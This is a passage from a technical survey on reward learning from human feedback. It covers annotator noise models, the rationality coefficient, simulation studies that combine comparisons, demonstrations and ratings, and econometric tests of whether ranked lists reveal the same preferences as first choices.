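new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × exp( reward / c ),

where c is the weight of the penalty. A gap of g therefore multiplies the odds between two replies by exp(g/c), and an error in the gap changes how often the model writes each one.

With c = 1 and two replies that are equally likely before tuning, the tuned model writes the better one exactly as often as annotators picked it. For the mixed annotator, this is 67.5% at a gap of 0.1 and 94.9% at a gap of 4, whereas tuning on the true reward would give 52.5% and 98.2%. The error at a gap of 4 can be larger when the original model favours the worse reply. If the original model writes the worse reply 20 times as often as the better one, tuning on the true reward raises the better one to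 73%, while tuning on the learned reward raises it only to 48%.

Aouad and colleagues explain when it is enough to know the order of replies by reward. Without a penalty, the order is enough for a model that always gives the highest-reward reply. With a penalty, two rewards that differ only by a positive factor lead to the same family of tuned models, because changing c makes up for the factor. Two rewards that share only their order generally lead to different models, but these models will still agree on which replies are more likely if the original model already writes better replies more often.

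No single value of c can undo the mixed annotator's distortion, because the right value depends on the gap. To match the effect of the true reward at c = 1, the developer would need c = 7.3 for the gap of 0.1 and c = 0.73 for the gap of 4.

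## Simulations in which the true reward is known

Researchers cannot directly check a reward learned from human annotators, because the annotators' true reward is hidden. In a simulation, researchers choose the true reward, write a program that answers questions according to it, and give the learning algorithm only the answers. They can then measure the error in the learned reward. Most studies train a policy on the learned reward and measure how much true reward the policy receives, and some also compare the learned and true rewards directly.

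Researchers choose both the true reward and the simulated annotator's noise model, so a simulation can't show how people answer. If the algorithm fits that same noise model, a good result shows only that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. Testing its robustness to misspecification requires a simulated annotator whose answers violate those assumptions.

### The cost of a wrong rationality coefficient

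Robotics researchers often set β to 1 for every type of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested what happens when this value is wrong. Their agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, and the true reward assigns a number to each colour. The simulated annotator demonstrates a path, compares two paths or chooses when to stop the agent, following the Boltzmann rule each time.

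The researchers first estimated β for each type of feedback from five answers about each of four known rewards. The algorithm then received five answers about an unknown reward and calculated a probability for each of 1,000 candidate rewards. The main measure was normalised regret, which is 0 if the resulting policy earns as much true reward as possible and 1 if it does no better than random actions.

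When the annotator's β was far below 1, assuming β = 1 led to much higher regret than using the estimated β, which did about as well as using the true value. When the annotator's β was above 1, assuming β = 1 barely raised the regret but increased the squared error of the learned reward, so underestimating β is safer for choosing actions than for measuring differences in reward.

Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it because the algorithm then gives mistakes too much weight. Suppose the true reward puts A one unit above B, a rival candidate reward puts B one unit above A, and the annotator picks B by mistake. That answer multiplies the odds of the rival against the true reward by exp(β), where β is the value the algorithm assumes. The factor is 1.1 for β = 0.1, 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 10. With only five answers, the other four may not correct the error.

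Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a low β is harmless when the annotator never errs, because the true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the algorithm assumes. This claim is too strong, and their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule. If A's true lead over B is 0.5, a candidate reward that gives A a lead of 1 makes the choice of A more likely than the true reward does. Still, a correct choice between two options always has a probability of at least 50% under the true reward, so it can never count heavily against that reward.

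Every candidate reward in the simulations had the same magnitude, so the algorithm could not compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward.

In these tests the annotator and the algorithm used the same rule with different constants, so the tests did not measure robustness to another kind of noise. A further set of simulations did this with an annotator that was short-sighted, paid too much attention to the most intense moment of a path, or overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The annotator then applied the Boltzmann rule to its distorted values, so no β described it correctly.

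Estimating β reduced regret when annotators were short-sighted or drawn to intense moments, but not when they were optimistic. For demonstrations from an annotator with both of the first two biases, regret was 0.37 with β fixed at 1, 0.11 with the estimated β and 0.05 for an algorithm that was given the biases. Under extreme optimism or very short sight, nearly all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour equally well, so estimating β could not help. This was true of very short sight even though the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour closely.

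Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people and told them which reward to use, so the true reward was still known. Demonstrating was hard because the agent moved six times a second and kept sliding if the person pressed nothing. Estimating β from four rewards improved what the algorithm learned about the fifth from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The clearest gain came when the algorithm chose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), although all 35 trials came from the same seven people.

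### When mistakes are informative

An algorithm that chooses questions also needs β to judge which are worth asking. Ghosal and colleagues calculated how much the best question of each type would teach an algorithm if β were the same for all types. Demonstrations taught it the most when β was high, but comparisons taught it more when β was low. A noisy annotator who can demonstrate any path will often pick one that reveals little about the reward, whereas the algorithm can limit a comparison to two revealing options.

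In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, while the default was 1 for all three. Correcting β mattered most for choosing questions, because the default did not reflect the greater reliability of comparisons. In another test, the default of 10 was too high for every type, and demonstrations were the most reliable. In that test, correcting β mattered more for interpreting the answers.

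A low β can even be an advantage. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) study an algorithm that is given each annotator's β and queries the annotator whose answer should most reduce the expected error. They find that this is often one of the less rational annotators, because mistakes provide information about how close two options are in reward.

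A small calculation shows why. Suppose the algorithm knows that A is better than B and considers gaps of 1 and 4 equally likely. The variance of its belief about the gap is 2.25, and it may ask one annotator for a single answer:

| Annotator's β | Chance of picking A if the gap is 1 | Chance of picking A if the gap is 4 | Expected variance after one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 60% | 2.24 |
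| 1 | 73% | 98% | 1.96 |
| 10 | 99.995% | almost 100% | 2.25 |

The annotator with β = 10 picks A whichever gap is the true one, so the algorithm learns almost nothing from the answer. With β = 0.1, the answers are too random to help much. With β = 1, picking B is rare but informative, since it raises the probability of the smaller gap from 50% to 94%.

If the algorithm doesn't know which option is better, the most rational annotator is the best one to ask. Suppose A is equally likely to be one unit better or one unit worse than B. An answer from the annotator with β = 10 is then correct with probability 99.995%, compared with 73% for β = 1. Moderately noisy annotators can still be better for learning how much better one option is than another.

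Barnett and colleagues assume that the algorithm knows β and that errors become rarer as the gap grows. The advantage of noisy annotators depends on both assumptions. If the annotator uses a ranking process with a constant error rate, they are equally likely to pick B for both gaps, and the variance stays at 2.25 whatever the error rate is.

### Comparisons and ranked demonstrations in one loss

LEOPARD, the method of Brown and colleagues, learns from comparisons and demonstrations at the same time. It treats each trajectory that ranks above others as the winner of a choice against all of them:

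P(t wins) = exp(β R(t)) / [ exp(β R(t)) + Σ exp(β R(u)) ], with the sum over every trajectory u ranked below t.

A comparison contributes one factor to the likelihood, the Bradley–Terry probability, and a complete ranking gives the Plackett–Luce model. The demonstrations form one large partial ordering, in which good demonstrations rank above everything the agent has done so far and failed ones rank below it. The annotator may also rank the demonstrations within each group. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the product of all these factors, plus a penalty on abrupt changes in reward between steps.

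Suppose demonstration D1 ranks above D2, and both rank above two of the agent's trajectories, which are not ranked against each other. If β = 1 and the rewards are 3, 2, 0 and 0, then D1 is chosen from the four with probability 0.68, and D2 is chosen from the remaining three with probability 0.79. The product is 0.54 and the loss is 0.62. Brown and colleagues prove that if this part of the loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the learned reward puts every ranked pair in the right order, because a single reversed pair would keep the product at or below one half. This guarantee is of little use with many noisy comparisons, because their total loss will exceed ln 2 even under the true reward.

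A simpler loss could depend only on the probability that some demonstration wins a single choice among all the trajectories. Suppose demonstrations D1 and D2 have learned rewards of 5 and 0, and the agent's trajectory has 1. A demonstration then wins 98% of the time, so the simpler loss is close to zero even though D2 is wrongly ranked below the agent's trajectory. An agent that needs to pass through behaviour like D2's to reach behaviour like D1's might then never get there. LEOPARD includes a separate factor for D2, which is only 0.27 here, so the mistake increases the loss substantially.

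The researchers tested LEOPARD on four simulated control tasks with 16 random seeds each. The annotator's comparisons followed the Bradley–Terry model. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, which also ranked them without error. One baseline was AILP, which combines imitation of demonstrations with a loss for comparisons. The other learned a reward from demonstrations and then adjusted it with comparisons. The table gives the average true reward at the end of training, using the best setting of each baseline for each task:

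| Task | LEOPARD | AILP | Demonstrations, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running robot) | 5,650 | 25 | 1,540 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | −172 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −684 | −1,720 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 2,630 | 150 | −766 |

LEOPARD's lead is large, but LEOPARD also used more information, since neither baseline can use the rankings of demonstrations. In Cliff Walking, the researchers excluded runs with extremely low rewards. This removed 2 of LEOPARD's 16 runs and 7 of the 16 runs behind the best two-stage result, which probably made the lead look smaller.

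Brown and colleagues then varied the types of feedback. They scaled down the amount of each type when they added another, so that the mixed datasets were not simply larger. The results, with standard errors, were:

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
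| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| Good and failed demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

No mixture of demonstrations and comparisons is best in every task. Replacing half of the good demonstrations with comparisons changes the result by less than two standard errors in every task, so the experiment does not show that this mixture beats demonstrations alone. The experiment also tests only a few fixed proportions, and the researchers leave a closer study of the proportions to future work.

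The comparisons matched the fitted model, so these results do not test robustness to noise in comparisons. In Cliff Walking, however, the simulated annotator judged by a different reward from the one the researchers measured, with extra credit for getting closer to the goal. The demonstration rankings did not match the fitted model because they contained no errors. With such rankings, the likelihood keeps rising as the learned gaps between demonstrations widen, so the smoothness penalty and the rule for stopping training help determine how large those gaps become.

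### Separate reward models or a joint one

Another way to combine feedback is to learn a separate reward from each type and average them. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* simulates six types of feedback in ten environments, including running robots and motorway driving. The types are ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description gives the average true reward of a cluster of similar states and actions.

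Each dataset contained about 10,000 answers, and the answers in the main tests had no errors. The researchers fitted ratings and descriptions by minimising squared error, and used the Bradley–Terry loss for the other types of feedback. They turned demonstrations into comparisons by pairing each one with random behaviour.

Policies trained on descriptions or comparisons of descriptions generally earned the most true reward, and other feedback types often matched or beat ordinary comparisons. Descriptions did well partly because the simulation gives the learner the true reward averaged over small clusters. Few people could supply such numbers for thousands of clusters.

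In the Ant environment, the learned reward correlated well with the true one but the policies did poorly, while some policies for a humanoid robot came close to expert performance despite a low correlation. Measuring only the policy's success in a simulation therefore can't show whether the learned reward is accurate.

The researchers combined the six rewards by rescaling each to mean zero and standard deviation one, then averaging them. They also tried giving a model more weight when its prediction for a given state and action was less uncertain. The combination matched the best single feedback type in Half Cheetah, but did no better than the average single type in Walker2d, a two-legged robot. Earlier trials went better without corrections, the weakest type, so adding a type can worsen the results.

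Baur and colleagues instead learn one reward from all the data. In their method, MAVRL, a neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of every state and action. They train it to make the comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops likely while keeping the rewards close to a prior distribution. A second network estimates the long-term value of each action, which the noise models for demonstrations and stops require.

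Each policy's score is the true reward it earned, scaled so that random actions score 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores about 100. Averaging separately trained rewards scored 94, 55 and 47 in the sparse, cliff and trap grid worlds, and 60 in Lunar Lander. MAVRL scored 100, 100, 95 and 94 in the same order.

All four types together also beat the best single type in each grid world, but they gave the algorithm more data: 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. In another experiment, the researchers limited every combination to 64 answers in total:

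| Grid world | Best single type, full data | All four types, full data | Best single type, 64 answers | All four types, 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 84 | 100 | 62 | 62 |
| Sparse | 95 | 100 | 70 | 53 |
| Trap | 78 | 95 | 75 | 46 |

With equal budgets, combining all four feedback types was no better than using the best single type in the cliff world and was worse in the other two worlds. The best pairs did better, with ratings and demonstrations reaching 99 in the cliff world and 88 in the sparse one. In three continuous-control tasks, including Lunar Lander, combining all four types matched or came close to the best single type.

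The researchers searched for the split of the 64 answers whose policy earned the most true reward, which a developer who did not know the true reward could not do. Demonstrations alone scored 80 in the cliff world with a single demonstration but only 45 in the equal-budget experiment, which allowed more demonstrations, so the scores also depend on tuning or chance.

For the grid worlds, Baur and colleagues also report EPIC distance, which measures the difference between two rewards, ignoring potential shaping, positive scaling and added constants. A distance of 0.71 means that the rewards are uncorrelated. With the full data for all four types, the distance in the cliff world was 0.48 even though the policy scored 100. As with order consistency, the best policy requires only the right ranking of the available actions, so a policy can score perfectly even when the learned reward has large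 errors in the gaps between actions.

### Weights and mismatched noise

The studies handle the relative weight of different answers in different ways, and their tests of noise differ too:

| Study | What sets the relative weight | Does the simulated noise match the fitted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | An estimated β for each type, and the choice of questions | Same rule in the main tests, but not in the bias tests |
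| Barnett and colleagues | The known β of each annotator | Yes, by assumption |
| Brown and colleagues | Mainly the amount of data of each type | Yes for comparisons; rankings of demonstrations have no errors |
| *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* | Equal weights, or more weight for less uncertain rewards | No: either no errors or normal noise |
| Baur and colleagues | The noise settings, with an average loss for each type | Yes in the main tests; a separate test uses wrong settings |

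None of these studies estimates the mixing weight as the probability that an annotator used a particular process. The weights in LEOPARD come closest to matching each feedback type's share of the data. Its training procedure first adjusts the loss for the size of each batch, then restores the proportions of the full dataset, so that 1,000 comparisons together do not get the same weight as one demonstration. The agent's own trajectories are an exception, because there would otherwise be enough of them to outweigh the rest of the data.

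*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* simulates annotator errors by adding truncated normal noise to the true rewards and then recalculating the answers. The paper uses β for the amount of noise, the reverse of its usual meaning. Comparisons flip mostly when two trajectories have similar rewards. This noise model differs only mildly from the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers acknowledge that it may understate human error, since people also press the wrong button or misunderstand the task.

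More noise generally lowered the correlation between learned and true rewards, though less for descriptions than for ratings and comparisons. Policies were often less affected, and moderate noise sometimes improved them, especially with corrections. The researchers suggest that noise makes the model focus on clearly different pairs. Noise may also help because flipping the close pairs gives information about gaps.

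Baur and colleagues made their simulated annotators much noisier than MAVRL assumed. For comparisons, the annotator's β was 0.01 and the algorithm assumed 5. A gap of 1 then gives the better option a 50.25% chance of winning, so the comparisons were practically random. For demonstrations, the true β was 0.1 and the assumed one was 10. They also added unmodelled noise to the ratings and made stops rarer than the algorithm expected. In the sparse grid world, the scores changed as follows:

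| Type with the wrong noise setting | Score using that type alone, before and after | Score using all four types (100 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 80 → 20 | 90 |
| Demonstrations | 95 → 10 | 50 |
| Ratings | 59 → 30 | 100 |
| Stops | 90 → 20 | 90 |
| All four | – | 50 |

The standard errors are as large as 17 points, but the other two grid worlds show a similar pattern. Good feedback of other types largely made up for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for a bad demonstration. This is likely partly because MAVRL averages by type, which gives the single demonstration a large weight. The assumed β of 10 also makes the algorithm treat nearly every step of an aimless path as deliberate.

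For comparisons and demonstrations, this test changes β but keeps the Boltzmann rule. None of the five studies simulates an annotator who makes errors at a constant rate or one who mixes choosing with ranking. The mixed annotator from the earlier examples shows why Ghosal and colleagues' remedy might not work for such annotators. In a calibration phase with known rewards, pairs with a gap of 0.1 would give a β ten times as high as pairs with a gap of 4. A developer who used the β from the close pairs on the wide ones would learn a gap of 0.4 instead of 4.

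## Survey experiments that compare rankings with choices

Economists and marketing researchers have asked since the early 1980s whether a person's full ranking reveals the same rewards as their first choice. Asking people to rank six products gives more information per person than asking only for their favourite, so a survey needs fewer people for the same precision. This works only if people order the bottom of the list by the same rewards, and with the same noise, as when they pick the top.

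The main tool in this research is the rank-ordered logit, the Plackett–Luce model with the reward written as a weighted sum of features:

r(A) = θ · x(A).

Here x(A) holds the features of option A, such as its price, and each coefficient in θ is the reward that one unit of a feature adds.

### The stability test

The model uses the same θ for all J − 1 choices in a ranking of J options, so dropping the lower ranks should give the same coefficients, only less precisely. To test this, the analyst fits the model to first choices, then to the top two ranks, then to the top three, and checks whether the coefficients agree within sampling error. A formal version gives each rank its own θ and uses a likelihood-ratio test to check whether this fits significantly better than a shared θ.

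In many real surveys the coefficients disagree. They usually shrink towards zero as the analyst adds lower ranks, as if people answered more randomly further down the list. Chapman and Staelin drew attention to the problem in 1982 and suggested using only the first few ranks.

Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, found this shrinkage in data on mobile phones. They also proposed a model that keeps every rank but lets the noise differ between ranks. With a separate rationality coefficient β_m for the m-th choice, it is

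P(list) = Π exp( β_m r(m-th option) ) / Σ exp( β_m r(X) ),

where the product runs over the J − 1 choices, the sum runs over the options not yet ranked, and β_1 is fixed at 1. If β_2 is 0.5, for example, an option with a lead of 2 wins the second choice 73% of the time instead of 88%. Researchers have often read a falling β_m as evidence that people are less certain about the options they like less.

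Hausman and Ruud's model uses the same β_m for everyone. Van Dijk (2009), in *Essays on Finite Mixture Models*, points out that its estimates therefore remain biased if some people fill in the lower ranks at random and others do not. As with the lapse rate, a mixture of careful and random answers does not follow a logistic curve with a smaller β.

### People who can rank only their top few options

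Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, let the ability to rank differ between people. Everyone shares the same θ, but each person belongs to a hidden class k, which can be any number from 0 to J − 1. A person in class k ranks their k best options by the Plackett–Luce model and puts the rest in random order. Class 0 orders everything at random, class 1 can only name a favourite, and class J − 1 can rank the whole list. For a person in class k, a list has the probability

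P(list | k) = [ Π exp( r(m-th option) ) / Σ exp( r(X) ) ] × 1/(J − k)!,

where the product runs over the first k choices and the sum again runs over the options not yet ranked. The last factor is the chance of any one order of the remaining J − k options. Analysts who assume the same k for everyone can leave this factor out because it is constant, but here it is needed to compare the classes. If π_k is the share of people in class k, the likelihood of the whole survey is

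L(θ, π) = Π_i Σ_k π_k P(list_i | k),

with the product over people and the sum over classes. This is a latent mixture with one draw per person, in which the shares π_k are the mixing weights.

For example, suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the three classes are equally large. The list A, C, B has a probability of 0.167 in class 0, 0.333 in class 1 and 0.179 in class 2, so someone who returns it has a 49% chance of belonging to class 1. Someone who returns A, B, C most likely belongs to class 2, also with a 49% chance.

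The analyst can test whether a class is empty by refitting the model without it. Because a class's share cannot be negative, the 5% threshold for the likelihood-ratio statistic is 2.71 instead of the usual 3.84. The model can also include classes for people who know their worst option as well as their best ones.

#### Simulation results

van Dijk's thesis contains an earlier version of the article and reports a simulation with four options and 1,000 people. Of these people, 30% could name only their favourite, 30% could rank their top two and 40% could rank everything. The table shows average estimates for four of the nine coefficients over 10,000 repetitions, with the root-mean-square error in brackets:

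| True coefficient | First choices only | Full rankings, no classes | Full rankings with classes 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.01 (0.14) | 0.62 (0.39) | 1.00 (0.11) |
| 0.80 | 0.80 (0.23) | 0.50 (0.32) | 0.80 (0.18) |
| 0.75 | 0.76 (0.12) | 0.54 (0.22) | 0.76 (0.09) |
| −0.50 | −0.50 (0.12) | −0.42 (0.11) | −0.50 (0.09) |

The ordinary model treats random lower ranks as real preferences, which shrinks most coefficients. The class model avoids this bias, and its errors are 19% to 28% smaller than those of estimates that use only first choices. The average gain is roughly equivalent to interviewing 70% more people. The gain is smaller if the analyst also allows for class 0, which is empty in this simulation.

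Even the biased model estimated five of the nine coefficients with less error than the estimates from first choices, because it used more data. This advantage would disappear with a larger sample, which would reduce sampling error but not bias.

#### Survey results

In the survey, 91 Dutch students ranked six platforms for computer games, including the Xbox, the PlayStation and an ordinary PC. The features were the hours a student spent gaming each week and whether they already owned the platform. The stability test failed. The coefficient on ownership was 1.78 when estimated from first choices and 0.97 when estimated from full rankings.

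In the six-class model, the estimated shares of students were 23% in class 0, 20% in class 1, 7% each in classes 2 and 3, 0% in class 4 and 43% in class 5. Classes 2, 3 and 4 did not improve the fit significantly. Without them, the estimated shares were 21% in class 0, 27% in class 1 and 52% in class 5, and the ownership coefficient was 1.71. Removing class 0 from the six-class model made the fit clearly worse, with a test statistic of 14.42.

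The classes also differed in average gaming time, which was 2.5 hours a week in class 0, 3.5 in class 1 and 4.6 in class 5. This makes it more plausible that the classes measure ranking ability, because people who play more should know more about the platforms. But gaming time was also a feature in the model, so this evidence is not fully independent.

The gain in precision is less clear than in the simulation. Van Dijk writes that the class model had the smallest standard errors, but the reported figures do not support this. The final model's standard errors are smaller than those from first choices alone for five of the eleven coefficients, the same for two and larger for four. Ninety-one lists is a small sample for estimating both the coefficients and the class shares.

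### Coherent rankings that fail the test

In *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, Yan and Yoo (2014) argue that the coefficients can shrink even when nobody ranks carelessly. If the noise is not Gumbel, the stability test can fail even if everyone knows their own noisy values and sorts them perfectly.

In their example, options A, B and C have rewards of 2.22, 1.11 and 0. The noise has a uniform distribution with the same variance as standard Gumbel noise. Out of every 96 people, the numbers who return each list are:

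| List | People |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 44 |
| A, C, B | 20 |
| B, A, C | 20 |
| B, C, A | 5 |
| C, A, B | 5 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

A comes first on 64 lists, B on 25 and C on 7. Fitted to these first choices, the model gives A a reward of 2.21 and B a reward of 1.27, with C at zero. It predicts that 78% (25/32) of the people who ranked A first will put B above C, but only 69% (44/64) did. The second choices therefore look noisier than the first, and fitting the full rankings reduces the two rewards to 1.85 and 0.88. If the noise is assumed to be normal, the rewards fall by similar amounts, from 2.33 and 1.30 to 1.97 and 0.95.

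The reason is that large positive errors are more common than large negative ones in Gumbel noise. A poor option can jump to the top more easily than a good one can fall to the bottom, so people identify the worst option more reliably than the best. With Gumbel noise and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, A comes first 66.5% of the time and C comes last 70.2% of the time. In Yan and Yoo's example the noise is symmetric and the rewards are evenly spaced, so both figures are 66.7%. The fitted model implies extra accuracy at the bottom that the data lack, and this shrinks the estimated coefficients. The manual for the statistics program Stata warns that reversing every ranking does not simply change the signs of the coefficients, and the same asymmetry explains why.

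Yan and Yoo then simulated 10,000 surveys for each of several noise distributions. All the simulated people ranked coherently. The table shows how often the stability test rejected a shared θ at the 5% level, and the average β_m in Hausman and Ruud's model for five options:

| Noise | Rejections: 3 options, 100 people | Rejections: 3 options, 500 people | Rejections: 5 options, 500 people | β_2, β_3 and β_4 (5 options, 500 people) |
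|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 6% | 5% | 5% | 1.01, 1.01, 1.01 |
| Uniform | 22% | 79% | 96% | 0.76, 0.68, 0.66 |
| Normal | 20% | 78% | 95% | 0.82, 0.71, 0.63 |
| Logistic | 21% | 77% | 94% | 0.85, 0.74, 0.62 |
| Mixture of two normals | 64% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.67, 0.53, 0.49 |

With any noise other than Gumbel, β_m falls steadily down the list, as it would if people grew tired or uncertain. A third simulation used features and coefficients from a real survey about electricity suppliers, with 1,195 simulated rankings of four options. Whenever the noise was not Gumbel, the test rejected a shared θ in at least about 99% of the samples.

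These results also weaken the evidence for Fok and colleagues' classes. A two-class version of their model would separate people who can name only their favourite from people who can rank all three options. If fitted to unlimited data from the uniform example, it would assign about a quarter of people to the favourite-only class, although everyone in the example ranks perfectly.

A failed test does not necessarily mean a worse reward, because reward learning depends more on the ratios between gaps than on their scale. In the uniform example, A's true lead over C is twice B's lead over C. The estimated ratio is 1.74 from first choices and 2.09 from full rankings, so the full rankings are closer to the truth. However, the model fitted to full rankings is worse at predicting first choices. It gives C a 10.3% chance of coming first, when the true figure is 7.3%.

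A ranking process can also fail the test. The Mallows model with φ = 0.37 and the reference order A, B, C gives the same first choices as the Plackett–Luce model with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. But when B comes first, the Mallows model puts A above C only 73% of the time, compared with 88% in the Plackett–Luce model. Fitting the rank-ordered logit to full Mallows lists therefore gives rewards of 1.79 and 0.89 instead of 2 and 1. An analyst could mistake these smaller rewards for a sign that annotators grow careless further down the list, although φ is the same throughout.

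### Models with other kinds of noise

If the Gumbel assumption causes the shrinkage, a model with more suitable noise should remove it. Nair, Bhat and colleagues tried the rank-ordered probit in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*. This model assumes that people sort options by reward plus normal noise. The probability of a ranking no longer splits into a series of independent choices, because someone who ranked A first probably has a high noisy value for A, and the model must account for this when predicting the next choice. Computing the probability of a ranking requires a multivariate normal integral, which made the model impractical until computers and approximation methods improved.

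Nair and colleagues also gave the probit a separate β_m for each rank, as Hausman and Ruud had done for the logit. If P_d(β) is the probability of the first d places on the list when the rationality coefficient is β, then

P(list) = Π P_m(β_m) / P_{m−1}(β_m), with P_0 = 1.

Each factor is the probability of the m-th choice given the earlier ones. With Gumbel noise, the formula reduces to Hausman and Ruud's model. Nair and colleagues compared the logit and the probit on simulated data and two real datasets, and concluded that the probit makes better use of rankings. They attribute the apparent unreliability of rankings to the logit's wrong noise distribution, not to mental effort. The real datasets matter most because a simulation with normal noise would favour the probit by design. But stable coefficients under a probit would show only that coherent ranking with normal noise fits the data,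 and some careless rankings might fit that model too.

Noise can also depart from the Gumbel assumption because people have different tastes. *The perceived unreliability of rank-ordered data* (Yoo, 2012) recommends letting the coefficients vary between people, and finds that this reduces but does not eliminate the instability. Estimates from an Australian survey about nursing jobs matched what this explanation predicts.

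#### Noise that varies within a person

In *A multinomial and rank-ordered logit model with inter- and intra-individual heteroscedasticity*, Castelein, Fok and Paap (2020) allow both tastes and noise to differ between people. As a person works down a list, they move between hidden phases, each with its own noise level. The phases follow a Markov process, so the chance of moving to another phase depends only on the current one. For example, a person might make their first two choices with β = 1 and the rest with β = 0.2.

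Unlike the class model, this model allows for lower choices that are noisy but not completely random, and for people who rank the top and bottom carefully but the middle poorly because they move into a noisy phase and back. It fitted rankings from a survey of political preferences much better when these patterns could differ between people than when everyone shared one noise pattern.

Castelein and colleagues allow for differences in taste because such differences can look like noise. If a model assumes that everyone has the same tastes, someone with unusual tastes will appear to answer at random. Some of the 21% of students in class 0 could be there for this reason, since the gaming model gives everyone the same coefficients. *Modelling heterogeneity in rank-ordered data* (Vijfwinkel, 2017), a student thesis, compared models of ranking ability with models of differing tastes. The two kinds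 of model led to conflicting conclusions about the same data, in simulations and in a real application.

The phase model still assumes Gumbel noise within each phase, so Yan and Yoo's objection applies to it. A better fit shows that one noise pattern for everyone is inadequate, but part of the improvement could come from compensating for a wrong noise distribution.

### Preferences that shift down a list of schools

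Lower ranks can also differ because people consider different things as they move down the list. Awadelkarim, Seshadri and colleagues (2023), in *Rank-heterogeneous preference models for school choice*, studied families who rank kindergarten programmes in San Francisco. These rankings help determine which school a child attends, so the families have more reason than survey respondents to rank carefully. The researchers trained their models on 5,115 households from one school year, whose lists averaged ten programmes, and tested them on 4,329 households from the next.

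They compared two ways to relax the rank-ordered logit. One gives each rank its own coefficients, as in the formal stability test, but pulls the coefficients of neighbouring ranks towards each other to prevent overfitting. The other lets the reward of each remaining programme depend on which programmes the family has already listed.

Separate coefficients improved predictions of first choices but made little difference at lower ranks. Taking earlier choices into account improved predictions at every rank, especially the lower ones. If fatigue or general uncertainty were the main problem, separate coefficients should have helped more at the lower ranks, because they can shrink there.

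The result is consistent with a family's rewards staying the same as it writes the list. Suppose some families want a Mandarin programme for reasons that the data don't record. A family that lists one such programme first will tend to list another second, so its first choice gives information about its preferences that the model leaves out. The assumption of independent noise rules out this link, and near-copies in a list of chatbot replies also violate that assumption.

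### Separating poor ranking from a poor noise model

Since the stability test cannot separate these explanations, Yan and Yoo suggested repeating it with an estimator that does not assume a particular noise distribution. Hausman and Ruud had used an early estimator of this kind, which works for continuous features, and found some evidence that its results were stable. *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data* (Yan and Yoo, 2019) presents a more general one. It chooses the θ whose rewards agree with the most pairwise orders in people's lists. Its central assumption is that the option with the higher reward ranks above the other more often than below it.

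With full rankings, this estimator recovers the ratios between coefficients under all the common noise models and mixtures of them, provided at least one feature varies continuously over a wide range. It converges slowly, like the sign estimator for pairwise comparisons, although a smoothed version converges faster.

Poor ranking does little harm to the estimated ratios, which also makes it hard for the stability test to detect. If people order the bottom of their lists at random, better options still rank above worse ones more often than not, so the ratios stay the same and the test passes despite the careless answers.

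Asking people the same question in two formats is more informative. When someone sorts noisy values, B stands above C exactly when B's noisy value is higher, whatever the noise distribution and whatever else is on the list. B should therefore beat C equally often in lists and in direct comparisons. The following figures apply this to the earlier examples and are not survey results:

| How people answer | Pair | Better option ranks higher in lists | Better option wins direct comparisons |
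|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent sorting with uniform noise | B and C | 72% | 72% |
| Same noise, but random order below the favourite | B and C | 59% | 72% |
| Mallows model, φ = 0.37 | A and C | 84% | 73% |

Rankings are less accurate than direct comparisons when the lower ranks are random, but they can be more accurate under the Mallows process. The Mallows figures apply when a person considers only the options on the screen, so that A and C become neighbours when B is absent. If the person instead takes both answers from one longer mental ranking, the two formats give the same results.

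With about 115 answers in each format, the gap between 59% and 72% would reach two standard errors. If only a quarter of people filled in their lower ranks at random, the gap would be smaller, and the experiment would need about 1,700 answers in each format. The analyst should also compare the first choices in the lists with answers to separate questions that ask only for the best of the three. First choices in the lists will be less accurate if people take less care over lists in general, but should be unchanged if people have trouble only with the lower ranks.

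Repeating a ranking task, like repeating pairwise comparisons, can help distinguish stable tastes from random ordering. But answers also vary when a person's noisy values change from day to day, so the analyst needs to compare pairs near the top of the ranking with pairs near the bottom that have similar reward gaps.

### What carries over to annotators who compare texts

A developer who collects ranked lists of replies can run the stability test without any new data. Because a neural reward model has no short list of coefficients to compare, the developer can train it once on first choices and once on full lists, then compare the reward gaps between the same held-out replies. Smaller gaps after training on full lists don't by themselves justify blaming the annotators or discarding their lower rankings. If all the gaps shrink by the same factor, the developer can compensate by adjusting the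 penalty weight in RLHF. If the ratios or order of the gaps change, the choice of which ranks to train on affects more than the scale of the reward.

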